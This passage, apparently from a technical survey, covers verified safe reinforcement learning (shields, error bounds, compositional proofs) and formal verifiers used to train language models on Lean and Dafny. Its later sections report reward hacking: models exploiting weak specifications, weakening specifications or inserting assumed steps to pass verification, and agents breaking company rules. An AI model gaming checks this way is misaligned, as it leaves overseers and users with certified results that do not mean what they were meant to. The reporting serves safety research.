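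The VELM paper tests the method on ten control problems, six of them from the SPICE benchmarks, and reports 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. VELM took almost no unsafe steps after its first policy, which acts without a shield. On cart-pole, SPICE's shield intervened in 81 per cent of steps and VELM's in 12 per cent, which left VELM's policy much freer to learn. The hardest problem was a molecular network with seven variables, where the system starts close to the unsafe region. VELM's shield intervened in 49 per cent of steps there, and the reward was lower than an unrestricted learner's. On average, learning the formulas took about 9 per cent of the running time and building the shields about 28 per cent.

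These benchmarks suit the method because their simulators are programmed with short equations that symbolic regression can recover. A formula made of sines and powers is likely to fit badly where behaviour changes abruptly, for example when a robot's foot hits the ground. Since ε has to cover the largest error anywhere, a few bad predictions would widen the predicted range in every state, and the verifier might find no safe controller.

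### How much an error limit taken from data is worth

VELM's safety proof assumes that ε covers the environment's behaviour. Data can support this assumption to a calculable degree if the model is fixed and its errors on n recorded transitions and m future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The largest of the n + m errors is equally likely to occur at any position, so the chance that it is among the future ones is m/(n + m). With 10,000 recorded transitions, the chance that some error in a 200-step episode exceeds the recorded maximum is at most 200/10,200, or about 2 per cent.

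This result holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but its assumptions are strict. VELM fits its formulas to the same transitions it uses to set ε, so the recorded errors understate future ones. The policy also changes from round to round and visits new states, where the errors may be larger. VELM learns a new model only after an observed transition falls outside the predicted range.

Proving a limit on the error in every state requires a further assumption, such as that the error changes by no more than a known amount between neighbouring states. The agent could then take measurements across the state space and bound the error between them, but the number of measurements needed would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

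### Learning a model from traces

In environments with discrete observations and actions, an agent can learn a finite model and apply ordinary shield synthesis to it. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) does this for a robot in slippery grid worlds with pits. The learning algorithm receives only what matters for safety, which is the type of terrain and which neighbouring cells contain a pit. It does not receive the robot's coordinates.

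The IOALERGIA algorithm first arranges the recorded episodes in a tree, where episodes share a branch for as long as their actions and observations agree, and counts the episodes that follow each branch. It then merges points in the tree if what follows them is statistically similar. Suppose the action "right" led to a slip in 12 of 100 cases at one point and in 9 of 80 at another. Chance can easily explain the difference, so if later observations match too, the algorithm merges the two points into a single state. This produces a compact Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies.

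The shield calculates each action's probability of staying safe over the next two steps and permits the action if that probability is at least 95 per cent of the highest available. For example, if the safest action has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a pit, the shield permits any action with a chance of at least 85.5 per cent. After every 1,000 episodes, Tappler and colleagues learn a new model from all the data and build a new shield.

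An action that the agent has never tried in a given state has no recorded effect. In the model used during training, such an action changes nothing, so the shield permits it and the agent can explore. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming that every untried action leads to a violation. They acknowledge that the method cannot enforce absolute safety, because the agent has to fall into some pits before the model can include them.

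The experiments covered 24 grid worlds, with 30 runs each and 30,000 training episodes per run. On the largest map with walls, all 30 shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while some unshielded agents still did not by the end of training. On maps where the direct route passes close to pits, the shield made little difference in the three smallest versions and helped in the larger ones. But results varied widely between runs, and some shielded agents on the largest of these maps still fell often at the end of training. On a third type of map, where the agents easily found safe paths by themselves, the shield had almost no effect.

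Size explains part of this pattern. On the three smallest maps with walls, the learned model had more states than the map had cells, and the shield did not help. On the larger ones, the model had fewer states than the map had cells, and the shield helped more as this difference grew. This is encouraging for large environments in which only a few features matter for safety. However, IOALERGIA converges to the true model only as the amount of data grows without limit, and it gives no guarantee for a finite number of episodes.

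### Keeping several models until the data refute them

SPICE, VELM and the learned shields all rely on one model at a time. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models instead. Each comes with a controller and a proof that the controller is safe if the model is accurate. The agent discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions that are safe under all those that remain.

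Suppose the strength of the actuator in the one-dimensional system is unknown, so that the next state is x + ba + w, and the candidates for b are 0.5, 1 and 2. At x = 0.8, an action is safe under all three if it lies between −0.85 and 0.05. If the agent chooses a = −0.8, the candidates predict different ranges for the next state:

| Candidate | Predicted next state |
|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
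| b = 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| b = 2 | −0.9 to −0.7 |

If the agent observes 0.03, only b = 1 remains. The next time it is at x = 0.8, it may choose any action between −1.7 and 0.1. The agent now has more actions available, and it never took one that could have been unsafe under any candidate model. It might have learned nothing from a more cautious action such as 0.05, because the three predicted ranges would have overlapped. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe a version of the algorithm that prefers actions likely to rule out a candidate. If every state offers a safe action that separates each false model from the true one, this version eventually finds the true model with probability 1.

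The safety proof starts from the fact that observations never contradict an accurate model, so the agent never discards it. Every action the agent takes is therefore safe under the accurate model, and the system stays safe at every step, including during training. This guarantee is stronger than SPICE's probabilistic one, but it holds only if one of the candidates is accurate. If the true value in the example were b = 3, the action −0.8 would take the state to about −1.6, and the agent would discard all three candidates only after the state was already unsafe.

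Writing a separate proof for every candidate would take a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer transform a model and its proof together. One transformation inserts a measured braking force, another adds a disturbance, and another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Their method can also learn linear differential equations from earlier data and derive a controller and a proof from those equations.

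In a cruise-control experiment, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration from episode to episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes and earned more reward than justified speculative control, Fulton and Platzer's earlier method, which had 204 crashes. The true model was among the candidates, as the theorem assumes, so the experiment confirms the theorem only under that assumption. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, a finite list of candidates will usually miss the exact value, so each candidate needs an error margin to cover the values between candidates.

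### From model error to real risk

If a probabilistic model's error is bounded, the additional risk in the real environment is bounded too. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the real probability. If the model and the environment run side by side from the same state, their random outcomes can be matched so that they separate with probability at most ε at each step. Over T steps, the real probability of a violation therefore exceeds the model's by at most Tε.

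The bound weakens quickly. With ε = 0.001 and 200 steps, a policy with a 1 per cent risk in the model could have up to a 21 per cent risk in reality. Keeping the difference within one percentage point requires ε = 0.00005. An agent would have to try the same action in the same state about 60,000 times to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a single overlooked outcome of that probability.

Latent world models reduce the number of states by compressing observations into an internal representation. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, reports that researchers have learned such models with a measurable abstraction error, which lets them verify neural policies approximately. The measurements build on bisimulation metrics, which treat two states as close if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states. According to Delgrange,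 current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored every state or that its data distribution does not change.

A changing policy breaks the assumption about the data. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot trains mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data didn't include the forklifts there. If the robot took the shortcut in one of every 10,000 training steps and the model was always wrong about it, the average error would be only 0.0001. But if a new policy used the shortcut on every trip, the model would be wrong on every trip.

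Safe policy improvement, a related line of research, keeps all models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one under every model. This resembles Fulton and Platzer's method, but it guarantees only that performance does not fall below that of the old policy, which may itself be unsafe. Delgrange notes that the established methods need a lot of data and do not extend to general state spaces. Recent work has proved similar theorems for deep reinforcement learning but does not provide practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

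Delgrange proposes foundation world models, which agents would reuse across tasks instead of learning a new model for each. Every part of such a model would have a reliability estimate, which the agent would update as it collects data. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had gathered enough observations there. In an unfamiliar environment, a language model would write a small program describing how the environment seems to work, a model checker would test the program against the specification, and the language model would revise it.

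The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. A model checker can prove that a program satisfies a specification, but only new observations can test whether the program describes the real warehouse. The proposal therefore still needs an error bound that remains valid while the policy changes. Delgrange lists such adaptive bounds among the remaining steps.

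## Can a large verification problem be broken into smaller ones?

The longest proof that Wu and colleagues obtained for a quadrotor with 12 state variables covered 15 steps, while a real flight lasts thousands. Long tasks often consist of consecutive parts, so engineers can verify each part separately and combine the results, an approach called compositional verification.

Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a storeroom, cross a hall and enter an office. Each subtask has an entry region, the set of states in which it may begin, and an exit region, the set in which it must end. For each subtask, the engineers prove that from every state in the entry region, the policy reaches the exit region without a collision with probability at least 0.99. They also check that each exit region lies inside the next entry region, so the next proof applies wherever the robot finishes a subtask. The robot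 therefore completes the first two subtasks with probability at least 0.99² and all three with probability at least 0.99³, or about 0.97.

This multiplication does not require the failures to be independent. Each proof covers every state in its entry region, so it holds however the robot got there, provided that the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

The bound weakens as the chain grows. Fifty subtasks with a bound of 0.99 each give a bound of only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, for the whole chain. For a guarantee of 0.97 over fifty subtasks, each subtask would need a bound of about 0.9994, which allows one failure in roughly 1,600 attempts. Worst-case proofs do not weaken this way, because if every subtask is certain to succeed, the whole chain is too, regardless of its length.

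In return, the computation for the parts adds up instead of multiplying. Suppose a verifier has to split every piece of its reachable set in two every ten steps. A proof over 150 steps ends with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 pieces, while three proofs over 50 steps end with 32 pieces each, or 96 in total. If a building has many identical rooms, one proof can cover all of them.

### Contracts for learned subtasks

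*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) builds a training procedure on this reasoning. A person specifies the entry region, exit region and time limit of every subtask. The procedure constructs a small high-level model in which each action runs one subtask. In this model, subtask c succeeds with probability p_c and otherwise leads to a failure state. Neary and colleagues prove that if the policy learned for each subtask c succeeds with probability at least p_c from every entry state, a plan is at least as likely to succeed in the real environment as in the high-level model.

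Each number p_c acts as a contract for the success rate that a subtask must reach. An optimiser chooses the lowest values that still allow some plan to meet the overall requirement. The procedure then trains whichever subtask is furthest below its contract. If a subtask exhausts its training budget, the optimiser caps its p_c at the success rate the subtask has achieved and looks for a new set of contracts.

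In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a labyrinth with a probability of at least 0.95. The labyrinth had 1,600 states, each combining a position and an orientation. One action in ten had the effect of a different action, and touching lava ended the attempt. The optimiser first chose the shortest route, which required a success rate of 0.97 in one of the lava rooms. The policy for that room reached only 0.88, so no plan through it could achieve 0.95. The optimiser then switched to a detour of five subtasks, each with a contract of 0.99, which give an overall success probability of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The procedure did not train policies for subtasks that neither route needed.

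Neary and colleagues' method met the requirement after fewer than two million training steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth needed about thirty million. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because their method is given the entry and exit regions in advance.

Their theorem is proved, but the success rates they put into it are estimates from 300 simulated runs per subtask. If 297 of 300 runs succeed, Hoeffding's inequality, which they suggest for this purpose, supports a success probability of only about 0.90 with 99 per cent confidence. For five such subtasks, the guarantee falls to about 0.60, or about 0.84 with an exact binomial calculation. The runs also start from randomly chosen entry states, so they measure average performance, while the theorem needs the success rate from the worst entry state.

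### Proving the probability of each subtask

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) prove the subtask probabilities instead of estimating them. They train each policy together with a certificate V, a probabilistic relative of the Lyapunov functions described earlier. V is at most 1 in the entry region and at least λ in every unsafe state. V shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step until the system reaches the exit region.

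A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never grows on average reaches 100 with probability at most 1/100. An earlier method therefore bounded the risk by 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound by also counting the steps to failure. In their example, V can change by at most 0.5 per step, so it needs about 200 steps to climb from 1 to λ = 100. With γ = 0.99, those steps multiply the average by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. This lowers the risk bound from 0.01 to about 0.0013. Over fifty subtasks, the overall guarantee would rise from 0.61 to about 0.94.

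The bounds in their experiment were much lower. An agent had to move through a square of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed every step. The state consisted only of the agent's two coordinates, and the interfaces were small squares in the centres of the rooms. Each subtask had a limit of four hours. The method proved nothing about a single policy for the whole route. It proved success probabilities of at least 57.7 to 75.1 per cent for individual subtasks, and at least 33.0 per cent for the best chain of three.

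The true success rate is probably far higher, since none of the trajectories that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the three policies touched a wall. Multiplying the bounds for the subtasks compounds their looseness. A 95 per cent guarantee across three subtasks would require about 98.3 per cent for each. The method also requires known equations of motion and a known noise distribution.

### Composing policies for rooms without known rules

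*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement of known rules. The agent has a map of how the rooms connect but can explore the inside of a room only through a simulator. For each exit direction, the method trains a policy together with a small abstract model of the room. A planner then uses the abstract models to choose an exit for each room. The planner has to keep track of which door the agent entered through, because the best exit can depend on it.

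The test environment was a grid of rooms, each with 20 × 20 cells, in which opponents moved around and sometimes chased the agent. The agent lost a life each time it came into contact with an opponent. DQN, a standard algorithm, failed to learn the way through nine rooms, even with extra rewards for approaching the goal. The new method needed only four policies, one per direction, because the rooms were similar. Delgrange and colleagues trained these policies for the nine-room map and reused them on larger ones.

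The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in simulation. It also compares the value the abstract model predicted with the value observed. Both values discount later successes, so reaching the goal after t steps counts as 0.99ᵗ.

| Rooms | Lives | Opponents | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
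| 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The policies transferred well to 25 rooms but hardly at all to 49. The predictions are roughly close to the observed values only in the first row and are between about 20 and 760 times too high in the other rows, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predictions.

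Delgrange and colleagues' theory bounds the gap between predicted and real value, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average gap in a room is at most 99 times the abstract model's error in predicting the next state. They estimated this error at 0.48 to 0.78 for the four policies, so the bound is at least 47, even though all values lie between 0 and 1. A useful bound of 0.05 would require an error of about 0.0005.

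Part of the looseness comes from the error estimate, which is 1 minus the average probability the model assigned to what happened. Even a perfect model of a fair coin would have an estimated error of 0.5. In rooms with randomly moving opponents, the true error may therefore be much smaller than the estimate.

### Checking only the states a policy can reach

Engineers can also shrink a verification problem without dividing it. A model checker that searches for the best policy has to consider every action in every state. When it verifies one given policy, it considers only one action per state, and the system may never reach most of the states. The model checker begins with the starting state, runs the policy to get an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. The policy's network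 runs once per reachable state, so the network's size hardly matters.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies a tool of the same name to a blood bank's platelet stock. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many wastes donations, while ordering too few endangers patients. The state records the day of the week, the number of units of each age and the pending order. A neural network with three layers of 256 neurons determines how many units of platelets to order.

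The full model has 1,684,220 states and about 20.4 million transitions. Calculating the risk of running out of stock under the trained policy requires a model with 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, which is over 99.6 per cent fewer states. The model checker Storm calculated a 2.9 per cent probability of running out within 200 steps, or 100 days, since the model divides each day into an ordering step and a demand step. In about half of these cases, stock never falls below five units before it runs out, so staff would have no warning.

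Apart from small numerical errors, these probabilities are exact for the model. But the model assumes a pattern of demand based on data from one region of the Netherlands and cuts off daily demand at 20 units.

The reduced model also cannot show whether a better policy exists. Here the full model was still small enough to solve, and the lowest achievable probability of running out was about 3 in 10 billion, so the learned policy is far from the safest one. Gross argues that the reduced model remains usable when the full one becomes too large. This is plausible, but the number of reachable states can still grow exponentially if demand or other random events lead to many different situations.

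### From small instances to large ones

Many systems come in different sizes, such as a warehouse with 3 or 300 robots. In *1–2–3–Go!* (2025), Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues solve small instances exactly with a model checker, train a decision tree on the optimal actions, and use the tree as the policy for a much larger instance. This can work because a test such as "fewer than three units left" means the same in a store that holds 10 units as in one that holds 1,000.

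The method avoids exploring the states of the large instance, so it proves nothing about how the tree performs there, though simulated runs can estimate its performance. The small instances may also lack a difficulty that appears only at scale. If a robot learns in corridors of up to three cells, its battery never runs low, so the tree it learns need not test the charge. In a corridor of 300 cells, the same tree could leave the robot stranded.

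A model checker can determine whether a policy that works on a small instance also works on a larger one, if the larger one is still small enough to check. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks for a transporter with two jobs. All six policies were optimal for that task. Model checking showed that with three jobs, four of the six still completed every job with probability 1 and two did not. This proves the result for three jobs but not for four. A proof for every size would need an argument by induction, showing that success with n jobs implies success with n + 1.

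### When decomposition fails

Subtasks can affect each other through quantities that their interfaces omit. If crossing the hall drains the delivery robot's battery, a proof for the office that assumes a full battery no longer applies. The engineers can add the charge to the entry and exit regions, but each shared quantity adds a variable to the proofs on both sides. If most variables matter in every subtask, dividing the task does little to simplify verification.

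In the grid world of Delgrange and colleagues, the opponents move between rooms, so their positions when the agent enters a room depend on what happened earlier. Training in a single room cannot reproduce this exactly. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the error bounds for single rooms still imply a bound for the whole map if training covers every entrance state that can occur. But this bound contains a factor that depends on how much the probabilities of those entrance states differ between training and use. If one state is twice as likely in use as in training, the factor is at least 2 raised to the number of states. With just one state for each of a room's 400 cells, that is about 10¹²⁰.

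Interfaces can also be hard to choose. A wide exit region is easy to reach, but the next policy must then succeed from more starting states. Reaching a narrow one may be impossible to guarantee. In the one-dimensional system, where a disturbance of up to 0.1 follows every action, no policy can guarantee ending within 0.05 of zero. Neary and colleagues leave the choice of regions to a person. In the nine-room environment of Žikelić and colleagues, the simplest route failed because the method could not verify one of its subtasks. For many tasks, such as tidying a cluttered kitchen, it is hard to describe the states in which one part ends and the next can safely begin.

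When many agents act together, each agent's environment includes the policies of the others. Suppose two cars approach a crossing, and the proof for each assumes that the other gives way. Both proofs are valid, but the cars collide because neither car is guaranteed to give way. Engineers can combine such proofs soundly if each car's safety at the next step depends only on what both cars have guaranteed up to the current one. The safety of the pair then follows by induction over time. This requires every agent to keep its guarantees, including agents that other companies built or that are still learning. Delgrange criticises existing policy synthesis methods for relying on fixed models and rigid assumptions about how agents interact. Without such assumptions, a verifier must consider the agents jointly, and the number of states again grows exponentially with the number of agents.

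## Could the approach reach language models and more general AI systems?

The transformer classifiers in the 2025 verification competition had about 70,000 parameters, while current language models have billions. No existing method can prove how such a language model will behave over a long task. However, developers already train language models on a large scale using formal verifiers that check the model's output without examining the network. The model writes a mathematical proof, or a program with a proof attached, and the verifier accepts or rejects it.

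### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. A user starts from a statement and applies tactics, short commands that transform what remains to be proved. One tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, and another might prove a goal by arithmetic. The tactics build up a complete proof, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks every step.

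Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats this process as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the list of current hypotheses and remaining goals, and an action is a tactic written as text. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so the agent does best by finding a short proof. If a tactic splits a goal in two, only the longer branch counts toward the return. With branches of three and seven tactics, the return from that point is −7 rather than −10. This rule encourages the agent to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

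A transformer with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then tries the most promising tactics in Lean. The training had four stages:

1. The network learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs.
3. A separate language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million formal statements in total.
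4. The agent tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network trained on the attempts that Lean accepted.

The third stage took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), and the fourth took about 80,000, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The imitation stage took only about ten TPU days.

Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translation process got 60 per cent right overall, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Mistranslations do little harm during training, because the agent can still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statement.

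AlphaProof also trains while it is solving the hardest problems. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and the agent practises on them. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The IMO column leaves out geometry, which Mathlib did not cover well enough.

| Method and computation per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems | Undergraduate competition (Putnam) |
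|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

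Other systems have since gone further. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis from MIT, reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level in 2025 and that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88 per cent of the problems in PutnamBench. (AlphaProof's Putnam figures come from a held-out part of that benchmark, so the two results are not directly comparable.)

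### Why the size of the network does not matter

To verify a network, Reluplex had to account for every input in a given range. Lean has to check only one proof at a time, and the amount of work depends on the statement and the proof, regardless of whether the proof came from a network with 3 billion parameters, a much larger one or a person. Similarly, the safety argument for REVEL's monitor holds for any network that proposes the actions.

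A poor network wastes computation but cannot make a false statement pass verification, so a prover can submit any number of attempts. According to Tan, the open system Goedel-Prover made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems.

This argument requires a checker without loopholes. During its search, AlphaProof temporarily marks some unfinished goals as proved so that it can work on the others separately. Leaving such a placeholder in the final proof would make it worthless. Hubert and colleagues therefore recheck every finished proof in the standard version of Lean and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

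### Programs that come with a proof

A single proof can cover infinitely many cases, which makes the method useful for software. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verus is a similar tool for programs in the language Rust, and Nagini for programs in Python. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate the format with a program that searches a list for a value x and returns a position i. It has three parts:

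- The specification requires that i lies between 0 and the length of the list, that x is at position i unless i equals the length, and that x does not occur earlier.
- The implementation is a loop that starts at i = 0, compares each entry with x, and stops when it finds x or reaches the end.
- The proof annotations state what is true on every pass through the loop, namely that i is within the list's length and no entry before position i equals x.

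The annotation is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start because there are no entries before position 0, each pass through the loop preserves it, and it implies the specification when the loop stops. The proof covers lists of every length and content. The program would still be correct without the annotation, but the verifier could not complete the proof.

Dafny passes the remaining logical steps to an automatic solver. Lean's kernel checks a complete proof, but the solver has to search for one and may fail even when the program is correct. As with over-approximation, such a failure can cause a false alarm but not a false proof.

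Ma and colleagues trained language models to write such programs. The model works as an agent with several turns to run the verifier, read its error messages, revise the program and submit it. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the verifier only accepts or rejects programs and every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

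Their reward therefore gives partial credit. Before an episode starts, the method counts the proof obligations of each kind that the task requires, such as conditions on the result, array accesses that must stay in bounds, and loops that must end. If N_c is the number of obligations of kind c and e_c the number that fail, the score for that kind is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

and the reward is a weighted average over all kinds. Suppose a program has three conditions on its result (weight 1), two array accesses (weight 0.5) and one loop that must end (weight 0.25). If only one condition on the result fails, the score is (1 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.75, or about 0.81. Because the counts are fixed in advance, the model cannot raise its score by adding obligations that are trivial to prove.

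It could still cheat by weakening the specification or by inserting a command that tells the verifier to assume the difficult step. An audit looks for both, and its penalties outweigh anything the model could gain:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
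| Difficult step assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues also trained a separate model only to write annotations. During the main training, this specialist rewrites the annotations of each submitted program, and the agent receives the better of the two scores. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the shares of unseen tasks with verified code were as follows:

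| Training | Verified programs |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reward only for a complete proof | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, without the specialist | 88.7% |
| Partial credit, with the specialist | 93.5% |

The trained models also improved on Verus programs, although their training included neither Rust nor the Verus verifier. This suggests that they learned something general about writing proofs. Other recent work also rewards intermediate steps, not only the final result. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) does it for training agents.

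### When the statement is wrong

A successful check proves that one output meets its formal statement. It does not show that the statement expresses what people wanted.

Suppose a task is to sort a list, and the specification requires only that each number in the result is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a verifier will correctly certify it. Ma and colleagues' audit would not flag the program either, because it leaves the specification unchanged. A better specification would also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input.

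Tan observed this problem when he trained open-source language models on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a set of programming problems. The verification rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs over several turns, the rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. The two sets of tasks differ, so comparing the results does not show exactly how much of the first gain was spurious.

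In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple says that an AI system would find feedback from a trusted proof kernel much harder to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That holds for the proof itself, but Tan's experiment shows that reinforcement learning can still lead a system to exploit weaknesses in the specification, which the kernel doesn't protect against.

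Language models can also write the specifications. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model proposes a specification for a given program, and Dafny checks whether the two are consistent. Consistency is a weak requirement, since every program that returns a list is consistent with the specification "the program returns a list." A specification derived from the code may also describe a bug as if it were intended.

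Another limit is that a proof about a model of the software does not verify the software itself, as a further experiment by Ma and colleagues illustrates. SWE-Proof pairs real problems in widely used Python projects with small Nagini programs that model how each solution should behave. Training raised the share of unseen tasks with verified Nagini programs from 56.3 to 100 per cent. When the agent also had to repair the real project, its repairs, which the proofs do not cover, passed the project's own tests for 72.5 per cent of the problems, up from 59.6 per cent.

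None of these proofs covers the language model's other behaviour. A model that has written a verified sorting program could give dangerous medical advice in the next conversation, and the proof would still be correct.

### Agents with contracts on their model calls

Many AI agents are ordinary programs that call a language model at certain points, for example to decide which tool to use next. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that proves properties of the whole program without proving anything about the model inside it.

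Each call to the model has a contract, a formal condition that the output must meet. A wrapper runs the model and tests its output against the contract. If the output fails, the wrapper runs the model again, and after a limited number of failures it uses a fallback already proved to meet the contract. The wrapper's result therefore always meets the contract, whatever the model outputs.

Suppose an airline's agent may issue a refund only after it has confirmed the customer's identity and the ticket's eligibility. The contract for the call that selects the next action would rule out a refund before both checks, and the fallback could be to decline the request. If each of the model's proposals independently has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the contract, and the wrapper allows five attempts, it will use the fallback in 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, of cases. Better training would make the agent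 more useful by reducing that share, but the contract prevents premature refunds however well the model is trained.

SEVerA builds such agents in four steps:

1. A language model acting as a planner proposes the model calls the task will need, each with a contract and a fallback.
2. The planner writes a program in a language such as Dafny that combines these calls.
3. The verifier proves that the program meets the user's overall specification for every valid input. It assumes nothing about the model calls except their contracts. If the proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again.
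4. Standard training methods adjust the models inside the program to earn more reward.

The proof from the third step holds for all possible weights, so the fourth step cannot invalidate it. This avoids the need for a new proof after every update in the same way as REVEL, with the contract in place of the monitor and the fallback in place of the shield.

In their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues found no violations of the specifications, and the agents performed better than the alternatives. On Dafny programs without annotations, SEVerA's agent completed 97.0 per cent of the proofs, compared with 86.9 per cent for the next best method. On a test of airline customer service, an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter language model completed 52.6 per cent of the tasks, more than a rule-constrained agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier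 findings that agents without such constraints broke company rules in 68 to 76 per cent of interactions.

These results also show how little a contract may cover. The airline agent failed almost half its tasks without breaking a formal rule. In another experiment, the agent had to turn word problems into mathematical expressions. The contract guaranteed that every expression was well formed, but only 66 per cent were correct. A contract that required the right answer would need a checker that could find or recognise it. Users also have to supply the checkers, and the guarantee depends on those checkers being correct.

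### Extracting what a network has learned

Contracts leave the network itself a black box. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that powerful AI systems should run only with a proof that they meet requirements set by people. Because a large neural network is so hard to verify, automated tools would extract the algorithms it has learned, rewrite them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. The code would then replace the network.

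Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the extraction step in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their method, MIPS, starts with a small recurrent network trained on an algorithmic task, such as adding two binary numbers digit by digit. It looks for a pattern in the hidden states that lets it replace them with whole numbers or bits. It can then represent the network as a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and MIPS writes the result as Python code.

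MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that wrote programs for the same tasks directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 could not, so together they solved 43. MIPS doesn't need human-written code to learn from, so it could be useful for algorithms that nobody has written down.

The experiment is far from what Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The networks were tiny, and MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks even though each had a short solution. A language model has learned grammar, facts and ways of interpreting ambiguous requests, and there may be no compact program for any of these. The trees extracted from control policies raise the same concern on a smaller scale, because they grew large or lost performance on the harder tasks.

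For tasks that a compact program can solve, extraction has become less necessary since 2024 because a language model can write the program and its proof directly, as the agents of Ma and colleagues do. Nobody needs to understand how the model arrived at them.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A general AI system does more than write programs. It might manage a power grid or plan a medical trial, where safety depends on the effects of its actions. David Dalrymple and colleagues described how guarantees could apply to such systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three components:

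- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

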